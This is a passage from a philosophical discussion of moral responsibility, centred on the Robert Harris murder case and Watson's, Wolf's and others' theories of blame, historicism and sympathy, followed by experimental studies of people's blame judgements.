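At midnight on the day of the arrest, a psychiatrist named Wait Griswold interviewed Harris. His report for the prosecution drew on ten and a half hours of psychological testing and scoring and three hours of psychiatric evaluation and reporting. He concluded that Harris was legally sane, because at the time of the killings "he knew right from wrong" and understood what he was doing. He also thought Harris had been able to "adhere to the right". Harris is not known to have said any of this about himself. Harris's lawyer did not enter an insanity plea.

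The prosecution called Griswold at sentencing to cast doubt on Harris's remorse. He diagnosed an antisocial personality and said the disorder's usual signs include callousness, impulsiveness and an inability to learn from experience or punishment. Under cross-examination, he agreed that people abused in childhood are more likely to develop it. He also agreed that he had not examined Harris since the arrest and that someone with this disorder could feel remorse, though he doubted that Harris did.

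The evidence of brain damage is less clear. A 1971 recording of Harris's brain activity was abnormal and suggested damage, which the doctor attributed to sniffing glue and solvents, but a 1977 recording was normal. The defence hired two psychiatrists before the trial, for $1,000 and $250, but called neither. His new lawyers later claimed that he had post-traumatic stress disorder, which they said psychiatrists had not yet recognised at his sentencing (*Los Angeles Times*, March 1990). Another *Los Angeles Times* article that month reported that tests the lawyers paid for themselves had also found organic brain damage and effects of his mother's drinking during pregnancy. The federal district court rejected his petition without a hearing on this evidence, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision.

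Agule explains that the record is so disjointed because nobody was trying to find out what a philosopher would want to know. At trial, the defence argued that Daniel had committed the murders, so there was little point in arguing that Harris had been mentally impaired at the time. At sentencing, the prosecution raised Harris's mental condition to rebut his claim of remorse, and in later appeals it came up largely in disputes about how well his lawyers had represented him.

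Harris fairly clearly knew what he was doing and knew that other people considered it wrong. He wore a mask to rob the bank and said he had killed the boys so that they couldn't identify him. This evidence doesn't show that he could appreciate why the boys' lives mattered, which is what Wolf's sanity condition requires. Griswold's finding answers the legal question about right and wrong, but a man could pass that test by knowing which acts are forbidden. Harris's diagnosis suggests that his moral abilities may have been damaged, but it doesn't show how badly.

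Governor Pete Wilson refused clemency, while expressing great compassion for "Robert Harris the child". In November 1991 the *Los Angeles Times* (1991) reported that Harris would be the first person executed in California since 1967 unless the US Supreme Court intervened. The state put him to death in the gas chamber in April 1992. In *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil*, Robert H. Wallace (2019) quotes a later postscript in which Watson described the execution. Moments before he died, Harris mouthed "I'm sorry" to the father of one of the victims. Watson wrote of Harris that "He was one of us" and that he was capable of friendship and remorse in his last years.

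### Blame as moral address

Watson's essay is mainly about a gap in P. F. Strawson's theory. If resentment responds to ill will, it is easy to see why excuses work, but not why exemptions do, since a child can be malicious and a psychotic person hostile. Strawson can't explain these exemptions by saying that such people aren't responsible. Richard Holton points out in *Free Will XI*, a lecture handout on Watson's essay, that being responsible, on Strawson's view, just is being someone toward whom people take the reactive attitudes, so this explanation would only restate that we don't take those attitudes toward them.

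Watson suggests that reactive attitudes are a form of moral address. Resentment contains a demand for reasonable regard, directed at the person who failed to show it. The natural way to express it is to complain to the wrongdoer, even if the resentful person never does. A demand makes sense only if the person addressed can understand it. A small child may know that hitting hurts but have little idea of what it is to hurt someone's feelings, or of what would count as a justification. Watson says that blaming the child often improves his behaviour anyway, but the child doesn't yet understand the demand being made of him.

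Watson tries to extend this to adults under great strain. Suppose a friend who has just lost his job is extremely rude to you. He can understand your complaint, but he would condemn his behaviour as much as you do, so your resentment is aimed at someone who doesn't really endorse what he did. Watson admits that this needs more work. One could say the rudeness shows exactly what the friend is like under strain. It is also unclear how guilt fits the theory, since moral address seems to require two people.

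The theory is attractive because it explains exemptions without appealing to determinism or the good effects of blame. Watson sums it up: "The boundaries of moral responsibility are the boundaries of intelligible moral address." The theory also gives normative competence a definite role, because a person needs enough moral understanding to know what others are demanding and why.

### The paradox of extreme evil

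The understanding that blame requires can't include obeying the demand, since we blame people only when they have disobeyed. But it may seem that the wrongdoer must at least share some values with his critics. Lawrence Stern, discussing Strawson's essay in 1974, wrote that when we morally disapprove of someone, we normally believe that he accepts the principles we are appealing to or could come to accept them. Strawson described the target of blame as a member of the moral community.

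Harris seems to fail this condition. Watson notes that Harris would have met an invitation to discuss what he had done with icy silence or murderous contempt. If people can address moral demands only to someone who might take them seriously, Harris is exempt because he is so evil. He killed two boys and laughed about it, yet he would be exempt from blame that someone who felt a little ashamed of a slightly cruel act would still face. This is worse than Wolf's difficulty with horrendous crimes. On her view such crimes are only evidence of insanity, whereas in the theory Watson is considering, rejecting morality would itself exempt the criminal from blame.

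Watson replies that "not all communication is dialogue". He thinks Harris means to convey something by refusing to take part in a moral conversation. By rejecting the moral community, Harris declares himself an outlaw from it. Watson contrasts him with small children and, in a different way, with psychopaths, because he thinks Harris's understanding is intact and his concern for others has been inverted. This is why our indignation grows when we see that he won't listen. Watson concludes that blame requires neither membership of the moral community nor a real prospect of dialogue. At this extreme, to blame someone is to denounce them after giving up hope of an adequate response.

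This avoids the paradox but weakens Watson's original idea that blame is addressed to someone, because the blame no longer expects an answer from that person. It can still count as address if Harris understands it, just as someone can send a letter knowing that the recipient will throw it away. The theory then depends on Harris's understanding, and the evidence for that is mixed. Harris told his sister that he had had his chance and taken the road to hell, and that there was nothing more to say. Watson treats this silence as a refusal, but he observes in a footnote that Harris seems here to accept responsibility for his life. The remark could come from a man who accepts the moral verdict on himself and sees no point in arguing with it.

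### "No wonder"

So far in the essay, readers know only about the crime and Harris's behaviour in prison. Watson then describes Harris's childhood and asks why it should make any difference. His childhood explains how he became so cruel, but it doesn't show that he was less cruel than he seemed.

Harris does seem to have been unable to form ordinary relationships or respond to moral considerations, and his childhood may reveal this incapacity. But Watson points out that the murders had already given us plenty of evidence of it, and that didn't soften our reaction. If the incapacity exempted Harris from blame, it would exempt everyone as bad as he was, including people with happy childhoods. The address theory also has trouble explaining why his childhood matters. As Holton says, whether we can communicate with someone depends on what he is like now, so how he got that way seems irrelevant.

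Incompatibilists, who think that nobody is responsible if determinism is true, can explain our reaction to Harris by saying that we stop blaming him once we see that his circumstances made him what he was. Watson gives two reasons to doubt this. First, we don't stop blaming him, but become ambivalent. Second, nothing in the story shows that he was bound to become a murderer, since some people survive similar abuse and turn out at least minimally decent. As Watson puts it, "The thought is not 'It had to be!' but, again, 'No wonder!'" Holton asks whether incompatibilists could say instead that we are troubled because Harris's character came from causes outside him, whether or not those causes guaranteed the result. This would answer Watson's second reason but not his first, since ordinary kindness and selfishness also have causes outside the person, and we don't feel ambivalent about them.

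A libertarian, who thinks free will exists and determinism is false, might say Harris must have consented to becoming the man he was. Watson asks what evidence there is for this consent. If the only evidence is that Harris turned out badly, the supposed consent doesn't explain why he did. And a boy who knowingly chose to become evil would already have been evil, so we would still have to explain how he got that way.

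Watson's own explanation has two parts, the first of which concerns sympathy. Harris was a victim, because he was abused against his will as a child. But as an adult he wholeheartedly accepted the suffering he caused, which makes him a victimiser. Sympathy for the boy and indignation at the man are both appropriate, but they conflict, and we can't combine them into a single attitude toward his whole life. Watson also sees Harris's cruelty as a response to the way others had treated him. Harris refused people the consideration that others had refused him, and after the murders he even talked about going out to kill policemen. The abuse was therefore part of his reason for being cruel as well as a cause of it.

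The second part concerns the reader. If it is unsurprising that Harris turned out as he did, I may wonder what I would have become in his place. Watson finds it disturbing that "one's moral self is such a fragile thing", and says that the thought produces an "ontological shudder" and a sense of equality with Harris. The thought suggests that I might have been just as vile and can't take much credit for having avoided it, though it doesn't make Harris any less vile. People who lived through something similar can judge better than the rest of us what they would have done.

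If determinism is true, then anyone with exactly Harris's genes and upbringing would have done what he did. Watson notes that this may not be a truth about me, because many philosophers think that a person's genetic origin is essential to who she is, in which case nobody with Harris's genes could have been me. Perhaps something in my own make-up would have protected me in his circumstances. Watson adds that I could take no credit for that, since I would only be congratulating myself on being who I am.

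We rarely know much about the histories of the people we blame. If history matters as much as it seems to in Harris's case, a lot of ordinary blame is hasty, and Watson thinks Strawson was too confident about it. Usually, one person's lack of standing to blame doesn't remove another's responsibility. If I often lie, it may not be my place to blame you for lying, but you are still blameworthy because other people could fairly blame you. That reasoning fails if everyone lacks the standing to blame. On Strawson's view, to be responsible is to be an appropriate target of reactive attitudes, so if nobody could appropriately have them, it is hard to see how anyone could still be responsible. Robert Wallace says this threatens to make the theory self-defeating.

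At the end of the essay, Watson separates blame from the desire for revenge. Strawson thought that resentment and indignation involve some willingness to see the offender suffer. Watson mentions Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who confronted their oppressors and demanded better treatment almost without malice. If blame without malice is possible, someone could hold Harris fully responsible for the murders and still want no part in the celebrations on death row.

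### Replies to the paradox

In a reply first published in 1998, Michael McKenna argues that a responsible agent needs only the capacity to take part in the moral community. Robert Wallace explains that, for McKenna, Harris must understand the community's values, because otherwise he couldn't mock and repudiate them. This keeps Watson's idea that blame requires understanding, but drops the suggestion that the wrongdoer must be willing to listen. I think this answers the paradox as stated, provided Harris had the right kind of understanding, but his mockery is weak evidence that he did. Someone can make fun of a religion while knowing only what believers say and do, and Harris might similarly have known what upset people without seeing why it should matter.

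McKenna also thinks the shudder is unwarranted, because given who you are now, you could not become like Harris. But this doesn't quite answer Watson's worry, which was about what you would have become if you had grown up as Harris did. McKenna does better when he distinguishes the emotions we feel from those that are appropriate. Sympathy may make it hard to stay angry with Harris even if anger is still warranted, and McKenna thinks we owe it to the victims to condemn him.

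Robert Wallace thinks something is still missing, since it can be reasonable to stop making demands of a person who ignores them. He imagines a boy named Charles who keeps cheating at baseball and doesn't care when the other children object. Eventually they stop penalising him and exclude him from the game, because he understands the rules and won't follow them, not because they think he is too young to understand them. Wallace thinks moral disgust plays a similar role with Harris. It presupposes that he is blameworthy, but people who feel it try to keep him at a distance instead of trying to get through to him.

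Macalester Bell argued that disgust can't be a form of moral address, because we don't want an answer from something that disgusts us. Wallace replies that it can work as an ultimatum that we won't deal with the person any more. He also uses disgust to explain the shudder, saying that Harris makes us feel degraded as human beings, whatever our own histories. Other people can have the opposite effect, and his example is Arland Williams, a bank examiner who survived a plane crash in the Potomac River in 1982 and repeatedly passed the rescue line to others until he drowned.

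The distinction between excluding a person and exempting him is useful, but disgust does little to resolve the paradox. If Harris is already blameworthy when we become disgusted with him, something else must make him so, and for Wallace, as for McKenna, it is Harris's understanding of moral demands. Disgust is also a risky guide to who is beyond reach. Wallace discusses 2008 experiments by Jones and Fitness in which easily disgusted people judged suspects in crime stories more likely to be guilty, and were more inclined to recommend long sentences and to call criminals evil. He answers that these results concern a personality trait, not every episode of disgust, and that anger has similar problems. He recommends disgust only as a last resort and says exclusion can be partial. But Harris's case is still a reason for caution, because the state permanently excluded a man who was apparently capable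 of remorse.

Other philosophers deny that blame has to be a form of address. Smith agrees that we typically make demands of people we hold responsible, but he thinks we can hold someone responsible without being disposed to do so. Suppose a rival opens a café next to yours and ruins it by insulting his customers and running out of coffee. You hold him responsible for the failure, although you never wanted him to do better or felt inclined to urge him to. Smith thinks that holding someone responsible means noting his inexcusable failure and being ready to trust him less if the failures add up. Watson could reply that the rival has wronged nobody but himself, like the gifted pianist who stops practising. The example shows that we can attribute failures to people without addressing them, but it leaves open whether resentment could exist without an implicit demand.

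Chad Van Schoelandt (2020), in *Once More to the Limits of Evil*, bases the objection on resentment itself. In his view, an emotion represents its object in a certain way. Fear represents something as dangerous, so it makes sense to fear a hurricane even though a hurricane understands nothing. Resentment represents a person as having shown too little regard for someone despite being able to understand the relevant moral considerations. The wrongdoer's understanding therefore matters because resentment would otherwise misrepresent him, not because he has to receive a message. This also explains how we can resent the dead. Imagining a conversation with a wrongdoer may still be a good way to find out what he understands. But Van Schoelandt notes that many evil people who are responsible are as impervious to moral appeals as monsters who are not, so the prospect of communication cannot be what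 distinguishes them.

This seems to me the simplest way out of the paradox. If resentment is not essentially communication, Harris's refusal to listen in his cell has no direct bearing on whether he was to blame. His blame depends instead on what he was able to understand when he shot the boys, but the psychiatric record is weakest on that point.

### Harris and JoJo

Philosophers often mention Harris and JoJo together as people whose terrible upbringings raise doubts about blame, but the two men differ in what they knew. Wolf stipulates that JoJo cannot see that having people tortured is wrong. Harris knew that the law and most other people condemned murder, and his remark about the road to hell suggests that he may have condemned it himself. JoJo's excuse, if he has one, is that he could not correct his ignorance. Harris could claim at most that he knew murder was wrong but could not feel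 the force of that knowledge or act on it.

Their childhoods were also nearly opposite. JoJo was a favourite son whose father groomed him for power, but nobody groomed Harris to be a murderer. His father denied that Harris was his son, his mother pushed him away, and he had to learn to fight in detention centres. JoJo grew up with stable but terrible values, while Harris lived with people who broke the rules that other children were learning to respect. One can pity JoJo for what his father made of him, but Harris is easier to pity because JoJo may have had a happy childhood.

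Unlike JoJo, Harris does not seem to have held cruelty as an ideal. Watson writes that Harris endorsed the suffering he caused, and Harris did laugh at the murders and call Daniel weak. But he also attempted suicide more than once, said that he had killed the boys because he wanted to die, and told the court he was sorry. Some of this may have been self-serving, and Griswold thought that Harris had feigned the suicidal gestures. Even so, it is very different from JoJo's resounding "Yes". A deep-self theory gives a clear verdict on JoJo, because Wolf tells us what he values, but not on Harris, who may have hated his life and himself as much as anyone else.

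Wolf's sanity condition is also harder to apply to Harris. At ten he cried over the death of an animal in a film, so he could once care about suffering, and by Watson's account he could feel remorse before he died. He may have lost the ability for a time, in which case he was less than fully sane, in Wolf's sense, on the day of the murders. Or he may have had it all along and shut it off, in which case he was sane, but his childhood would have made the ability harder for him to use.

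## Three explanations of why Harris's past matters

Many people become uneasy about blaming Harris when they learn about his childhood, and philosophers explain this unease in three ways. His childhood may have damaged his ability to see moral reasons or act on them. It may directly reduce the blame he deserves, whatever abilities it left him with. Or he may be just as blameworthy as he first seemed, and people are uneasy because they also feel sorry for him.

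These explanations are hard to choose between in Harris's own case because nobody knows how much damage his childhood did. Suppose instead that two men, Hal and Ned, each shoot a stranger to steal his car. Hal had a childhood like Harris's. Ned's parents loved him and taught him to care about other people, but he turned out badly anyway. They now have the same values, ability to see moral reasons and self-control, and differ only in their pasts and in what they remember of them. Watson thought Harris's cruelty was partly a response to how others had treated him, which may matter, but the example leaves this out because Hal and Ned both just want a car.

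### Damage to present abilities

Agule uses "ahistoricism" for the view that a bad history matters only because of the damage it leaves. On this view, Hal and Ned are equally blameworthy. Ahistoricists accept that abuse can harm a person's moral abilities, but they think blameworthiness depends on the state of those abilities when the person acts.

Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, sets out a theory that fits this description, which he developed with Dana Nelkin. A person is responsible for doing wrong only if he had a fair opportunity to avoid it. He needs normative competence, and he must also be free from undue interference, such as threats. Brink then writes the amount of blame or punishment a person deserves as a product:

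P ∝ D = W × R

Blame or punishment should be proportional to desert, which depends on how wrong the act was and how responsible the person was for it. If murder scored 100 for wrongness and car theft scored 5, someone who was 60 per cent responsible for a murder would deserve 60, far more than the 5 a fully responsible car thief would deserve. Harris's childhood could therefore have greatly reduced his blame and still left him gravely blameworthy. Brink adds that mercy can be a reason to punish someone less than he deserves, so a governor could spare a murderer's life without thinking him any less to blame.

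The theory needs a standard for how competent a responsible person must be. If it required people always to recognise good reasons and act on them, no wrongdoer would be responsible. But it isn't enough that a person would respond to reasons in one extreme situation. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, discuss Alfred Mele's example of Fred, whose fear of going outside has kept him at home for ten years. He missed his daughter's wedding, although he would have left the house if it had been on fire. Fischer and Ravizza count Fred as responsible for staying at home but would not blame him for it. Brink uses a similar case to argue that a responsible person must recognise reasons and act on them with some regularity. He admits that this is vague, but competence comes in degrees, and Agule notes that Nelkin, Brink and others allow for partial responsibility. If Harris was partly responsible,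 it makes sense to blame him but be reluctant to blame him fully.

Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, suggests how abuse might have reduced Harris's responsibility. The psychiatrist Bruce Perry and colleagues argued in 1995 that repeated trauma can make children oversensitive to danger, so that even minor stress sets off a full alarm response. Harris planned the robbery, but he seems to have decided to kill the boys at the last moment, when he worried they would identify him. Agule does not think misjudging this risk would excuse him, since even a real risk would not have justified killing them. But if alarm kept him from weighing other considerations, and he also had poor control over his impulses, he may have been less responsible for the murders than for the robbery. Agule thinks the abuse almost certainly also damaged Harris's capacity for empathy,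 which helps people notice moral reasons and act on them.

The facts of the crime only partly fit this explanation. Harris chased one boy and then went back to shoot the other again, so he had some time to take in what he was doing. Agule concedes that Harris may have had enough self-control to be responsible. He also reports the Ninth Circuit's more general worry that some diagnosable condition might be behind every crime as vicious as this one.

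Watson objected that the murders already showed Harris's incapacity before anyone mentioned his childhood. An ahistoricist can answer that we can't tell from a vicious murder whether the killer was unable to respond to moral reasons or simply didn't. A childhood like Harris's makes it more likely that he was unable to, so we can reasonably become less confident in blaming him when we learn of it.

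With Hal and Ned, the past can't be evidence of this kind, because the example stipulates that their abilities are equal. If Hal still seems less to blame, that counts against ahistoricism, but not very strongly, because people may not fully accept the stipulation. They know that childhoods like Hal's often do lasting damage, and may still assume that his did.

### Ownership and moral education

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, uses "historicism" for the view that an agent's past can directly affect his blameworthiness. This implies that a person may be responsible for an action even if his psychological twin is not responsible for doing the same thing.

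Fischer and Ravizza, in *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, defend a moderate version. They think a person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism that is her own. By a mechanism they mean the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary practical reasoning, and it becomes her own when she takes responsibility for it. As Agule explains, this has three requirements:

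1. She sees herself as the source of her behaviour, and sees that her choices have effects in the world.
2. She accepts that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes.
3. She bases these views of herself on the evidence in an appropriate way.

People normally come to meet these requirements through moral education. A boy who punches his sister sees that she cries because of what he chose to do. His parents react as if he were already a responsible agent, and he gradually learns to think of himself as one.

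Harris had nothing like an ordinary moral education, and Agule thinks it plausible that Harris never had the opportunity to take responsibility in this sense. But Harris seems to have met the first two requirements, because his remark about the road to hell suggests he thought that his choices had mattered and that other people could blame him for them. It is less clear that he met the third, because a child whose parents hit him for no good reason has little evidence about what others can fairly blame him for.

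On this theory, Ned is responsible for shooting the stranger, but Hal is not if his upbringing gave him no proper basis for his view of himself. A terrible childhood doesn't automatically do this. If Hal had a grandmother who treated him fairly, he could have learned from her what his parents failed to teach him, and would then be as responsible as Ned.

Agule doubts that these requirements support historicism. If someone doesn't think of himself as a fair target of blame, he may ignore it or be confused by it, but this shows only that blaming him may not work, not that he isn't responsible. The requirement that a responsible person believe his choices have effects is more plausible, but he could meet it just by having the belief when he acts. Only the third requirement is about history, and Agule thinks we should accept it only if we can't explain cases like Harris's another way.

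The second requirement also seems to excuse the wrong people. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Mele's example of Phil, who decides after much reflection that moral responsibility is a useful myth. Phil still cares about other people's welfare and acts accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza accept that he isn't an apt target of the reactive attitudes, because he doesn't see his own behaviour as an exercise of freedom. But it is hard to believe that Ned could escape blame for a murder by coming to agree with Phil.

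Another difficulty concerns people with no past at all. Mele distinguishes positive historical requirements, on which a responsible agent must have a certain kind of past, from negative ones, on which she must only lack a certain kind of past. If there is a positive requirement, nobody can be responsible for the first thing they ever do. This is harmless for babies, but suppose a scientist makes an exact copy of the adult Ned, and the first thing the copy does is shoot someone for his car. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement is positive, so they would have to exempt the copy even though he differs from Ned only in his past. A negative requirement avoids this problem. It could also exempt Hal, if severe abuse is something a responsible person's past must not contain.

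### Implanted values

Historicists rely heavily on cases in which someone interferes with a person's mind. Michael Bratman put one such case to Fischer and Ravizza. Scientists secretly operate on Judith, who has always been peaceful, to give her a strong desire to be violent, and she attacks a friend. She could have resisted the desire, but perhaps only if that had been necessary to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. Bratman thinks she is culpable. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe, and say that she isn't responsible until she takes responsibility for her new motives, for example by finding out about the surgery and accepting its results. They admit that small differences in how such cases are described can change people's intuitions about them.

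Talbert argues that a person can be blameworthy even for acting on values that others forcibly implanted in her. His main example, also from Mele, is a philosopher called Beth. Her dean wants her to be as productive as her colleague Ann, so he hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth is now devoted to her work and entirely happy about it. Mele thinks she only appears to govern herself because, unlike Ann, she had no part in developing her values.

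Talbert then supposes that Beth's new ambition leads her to injure Ann deliberately, to hold up Ann's research. He thinks Ann can reasonably resent this, because a cool and reflective person hurt her out of contempt. If Beth were beyond blame, Ann would have to regard her injury as she would an accident or a mauling by a wild animal. Talbert follows Strawson in treating blame as a response to ill will, and Beth's ill will is real wherever it came from. Frankfurt held a similar view, and Agule quotes his blunter statement of it: "The fact that someone is a pig warrants treating him like a pig". Frankfurt made an exception for someone who is a pig against his will.

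Talbert accepts that manipulation sometimes excuses people. In *The Manchurian Candidate*, scientists brainwash soldiers to act without using their own judgement. Manipulators might also implant an urge too strong for anyone to resist. These victims are blameless because their judgement plays no part in what they do, and anyone else in that position would be blameless too, even without manipulation. Beth, however, uses her judgement when she decides that her career matters more than Ann's safety.

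Talbert also asks how long Beth's exemption lasts. It is hard to believe she could go ten years without doing anything that deserved praise or blame. But if she isn't responsible on the first day, it is not obvious what could make her responsible later, since she would be using her implanted values to decide whether to keep them. Fischer and Ravizza could say she becomes responsible by accepting her new values, but Beth accepts them immediately.

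A historicist might reply that Beth would be responsible if she had helped to form her own values. Talbert discusses another of Mele's characters, Chuck, who enjoys killing people. When Chuck was younger, he sometimes felt guilty about torturing animals, so he deliberately trained himself not to. In this version of the story, psychologists replace Beth's values with Chuck's while she sleeps, and she wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. Mele suggests that Chuck is responsible for what he does and Beth is not. Talbert's reply is much like the one Watson gave to the idea that Harris had consented to becoming evil. Talbert argues that the younger Chuck must already have had some of the values he went on to strengthen, and that he didn't choose those. If people can be blamed for acting on their values only when they are responsible for having them, Chuck can't be blamed either.

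Matheson (2023), in *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, takes a position between these two. He argues that people who freely and knowingly manipulate themselves are not always fully responsible for what they do afterwards, but are more responsible than people whom others have manipulated. If he is right, a person's history could affect how responsible they are without settling whether they are responsible at all.

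If Talbert is right, Hal and Ned are equally to blame, because each of them cared less about a stranger's life than about a car. His appeal to the victim's point of view does not settle the matter, because victims can reasonably resent someone until they learn of an excuse. If Ann found out about the brainwashing, she might well direct most of her anger at the dean. Even if we excuse Beth, we need not excuse Hal. Beth is hard to blame partly because she was a kind person when she went to bed, and it is natural to see that person as another victim. Hal had no earlier adult character for anyone to erase. His values developed as he grew up, as Ned's did, though in much worse conditions.

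### Pereboom's source argument

Chuck's case can also lead to the opposite conclusion. If nobody chose the values from which they started, perhaps nobody is to blame for anything. The philosopher Derk Pereboom accepts this conclusion, and thinks that cases like Harris's help to show why it is true. Agule sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Harris is not responsible for the murders.
2. The best explanation is that the murders were the product of factors beyond his control, because his history gave him the character from which he acted.
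3. Everyone's actions are the product of factors beyond their control.
4. So nobody is responsible for anything.

On this view, neither Hal nor Ned deserves blame. This is easier to see in Hal's case because we know what made him cruel. But Ned didn't choose his parents or his temperament, and something he didn't choose must also explain why he didn't become a decent man despite growing up in a good home.

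Many people still blame Harris and would reject the first step. The second step can also be challenged. If Harris is less than fully responsible, this may be because his abilities were poor or he had no proper moral education, and neither is true of everyone. Pereboom could use Hal and Ned, who have the same abilities, to rule out the first explanation. But someone who is sure that Ned is to blame, and who sees no relevant difference between the two men, should conclude that Hal is to blame too.

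Fischer has used the ownership condition to argue against Pereboom. Two of Pereboom's examples concern a man called Plum. In the first, other people manipulate Plum directly and immediately. In the second, they design him at the beginning of his life and then leave him alone. According to Pereboom's reply, *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in the second case but not in the first. If so, Hal isn't exempt just because other people formed his character when he was young. He would be exempt only if his upbringing lacked something he needed to take responsibility for himself.

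### Blame and sympathy

Agule thinks philosophers have been too quick to treat our unease about Harris as a judgement about his responsibility. Two responses can both be fitting and still conflict. If a good friend wins an award that you wanted, you may be both happy for her and envious. Similarly, it is fitting both to blame Harris for doing something terrible and to sympathise with him because he suffered terribly.

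Blame conflicts with sympathy because it involves more than judging that someone is responsible for doing wrong. That judgment alone would cause no conflict, since we can easily believe both that a man is a murderer and that his father beat him. But people who blame someone also tend to avoid him and want him punished, while people who sympathise with him want to protect him and make things better. Agule thinks blame and sympathy also affect what people notice. An angry person looks for signs of ill will and overlooks possible excuses, while a sympathetic person pays attention to what the wrongdoer has been through. If Harris suffers in prison, blame makes his suffering seem good, while sympathy makes it seem regrettable.

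Agule argues that blame and sympathy conflict because people probably judge what happens to a man by comparison with how he is now. Blame makes them want him to end up worse off than he is, sympathy makes them want him to end up better off, and he can't end up both. This is Agule's reply to the objection that the two can simply be added together, as when a prison punishes a man by locking him up and also gives him therapy. He leaves it to psychologists to find out whether people really think this way. He also accepts that the conflict is weaker when someone isn't actively feeling both, as when a person is angry with Harris today and feels sorry for him tomorrow.

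Agule's main argument is that we would still feel uneasy about Harris even if we knew which theory of responsibility was true and exactly what he was able to understand and control. We could then say whether, and to what degree, he was responsible, and this would end our unease if uncertainty about his responsibility were its only source. Agule thinks the unease would remain because whatever we did would leave out part of a response that Harris deserved. He therefore denies that the unease is good evidence of reduced responsibility. The same applies to Beth and Judith, since anyone whose mind has been secretly altered is a victim and deserves sympathy.

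Agule's view is close to McKenna's view that sympathy can soften our anger at Harris without making the anger any less warranted. But McKenna treats the softening as a psychological effect on us, whereas Agule thinks Harris merits sympathy. On Agule's view, someone who felt no sympathy would lack a response that Harris merits, even if she was right about how much to blame him.

If Agule is right, we can blame Hal and Ned equally and still find Hal's case more troubling, because only Hal had a childhood that calls for sympathy. This removes one reason for thinking that Hal is less blameworthy than Ned, but it doesn't prove that they are equally to blame. Agule assumes that at least some people with bad histories are at least partly responsible, and he says his argument is compatible with historicism.

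Sympathy may not fully explain our unease, however. Suppose a third man, Owen, has the same values and abilities as Hal and Ned, and shoots someone for the same reason. He had loving parents but spent his childhood in severe pain from an illness, which had nothing to do with how he turned out. Owen deserves great sympathy, so if Agule's explanation were complete, we should be as torn about him as about Hal. But Watson's "No wonder!" would be an odd response to Owen's illness, because the illness doesn't help us understand why he killed anyone. If Hal troubles us more than Owen does, it matters to us that Hal's suffering helped make him a murderer, not just that he suffered.

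Agule mentions Kirstine la Cour's suggestion that philosophers could describe the childhood before the crime, which could help to test his explanation. They usually describe the crime first, as Watson did. Agule thinks blame may be harder to shift than sympathy. If so, people who hear about Harris's childhood first might respond differently to him than those who hear about the murders first, even though both groups end up with the same information about what he was able to do.

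## What people say about JoJo, a racist and Huckleberry Finn when asked

Philosophers usually judge cases like JoJo's by their own reactions. Wolf's objection to deep-self theories relies on the reaction that JoJo does not seem responsible, which she expects readers to share. In 2010, Faraci and Shoemaker tested whether people do share it by giving versions of the story to students at Bowling Green State University.

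### Three dictators

Each student read one of three stories, and thirty students read each story. They rated how blameworthy the dictator was for sending people to prison, death or torture chambers, from 1 (not at all blameworthy) to 7 (completely blameworthy), with 4 meaning "somewhat". Faraci and Shoemaker asked about blame because "responsible" has too many everyday meanings. For example, someone might call JoJo irresponsible just because he neglects his duties.

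One story described a dictator with JoJo's name, habits and resounding "Yes", but did not mention his childhood. Another was close to Wolf's original, though Faraci and Shoemaker added that the country was "entirely cut off from the outside world". They also removed Wolf's comments that JoJo's values were not surprising and that his way of life expressed a "crazy sort of power", because these might have swayed students toward her verdict. In the third, the isolated JoJo spends a year in a developed country when he turns 21. He learns there that other leaders treat their subjects with respect because they value their subjects' lives, but he goes home and behaves like his father anyway.

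The dictator with no stated childhood averaged 5.8, and half the students who read about him chose 7. The isolated JoJo averaged 4.77. His most common rating was 6, and nobody gave him a 1. The JoJo who had lived abroad averaged 4.93. The gap between the dictator with no stated childhood and the isolated JoJo was statistically significant (p = 0.023), meaning a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the stories made no difference. The gap between the dictator with no stated childhood and the JoJo who had lived abroad just missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.072). The two JoJos did not differ significantly.

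The students therefore seem to have treated JoJo's background as a partial excuse. This counts against Wolf's assumption that readers will share her reaction, but gives some support to the weaker claim that such a background reduces blame. We can't tell whether the students were responding to JoJo's father, his isolation or both, because the description of the other dictator mentioned neither a childhood nor an isolated country.

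Faraci and Shoemaker expected the year abroad to increase blame, because they thought JoJo's problem was ignorance and the year gave him a chance to learn. Wolf could say that the students saw no difference because they thought JoJo was unable to learn, which is the incapacity she had in mind. Faraci and Shoemaker reply that people often overlook evidence against what they already believe, so JoJo could have stayed ignorant while still being able to learn. They also suggest that students may have thought he had plenty of chances to see that cruelty was wrong before he left home. Any of these explanations could be right, since nobody asked the students what they thought JoJo was able to learn. The sample was also small, at thirty people per story, and Faraci and Shoemaker suspected that a larger one might have shown a difference.

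### Tom the racist

Faraci and Shoemaker's *Huck vs. JoJo* (2014) used a more ordinary wrongdoer. Tom is a white man who regards everyone who isn't white as inferior and thinks it is his duty to humiliate them whenever he can. At 25 he moves to another town, where he sees a Black man who has tripped and fallen, and spits on him.

In one version, Tom grew up in New Orleans and learned to respect all people equally, but decided as an adult to become a proud racist. In the other, he grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, where people taught him the racism he later embraced. Each version had 84 readers. On the same scale as before, they gave New Orleans Tom an average blame rating of 6.68 and bayou Tom 5.40. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) and about as large as the one between the dictator with no stated childhood and the isolated JoJo.

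So the effect isn't specific to dictators. But the two Toms differ in more than what they learned as children. New Orleans Tom knew better and rejected what he knew, and readers may have judged him harshly for that. Some of the gap could therefore come from readers blaming him more, rather than from their excusing bayou Tom.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the river with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that slaves are property and that helping one escape is stealing. He writes a note telling Jim's owner where Jim is, but tears it up when he remembers how kind Jim has been, although he thinks he will go to hell for it. Unlike JoJo, who follows his conscience in doing something terrible, Huck does the right thing by going against his.

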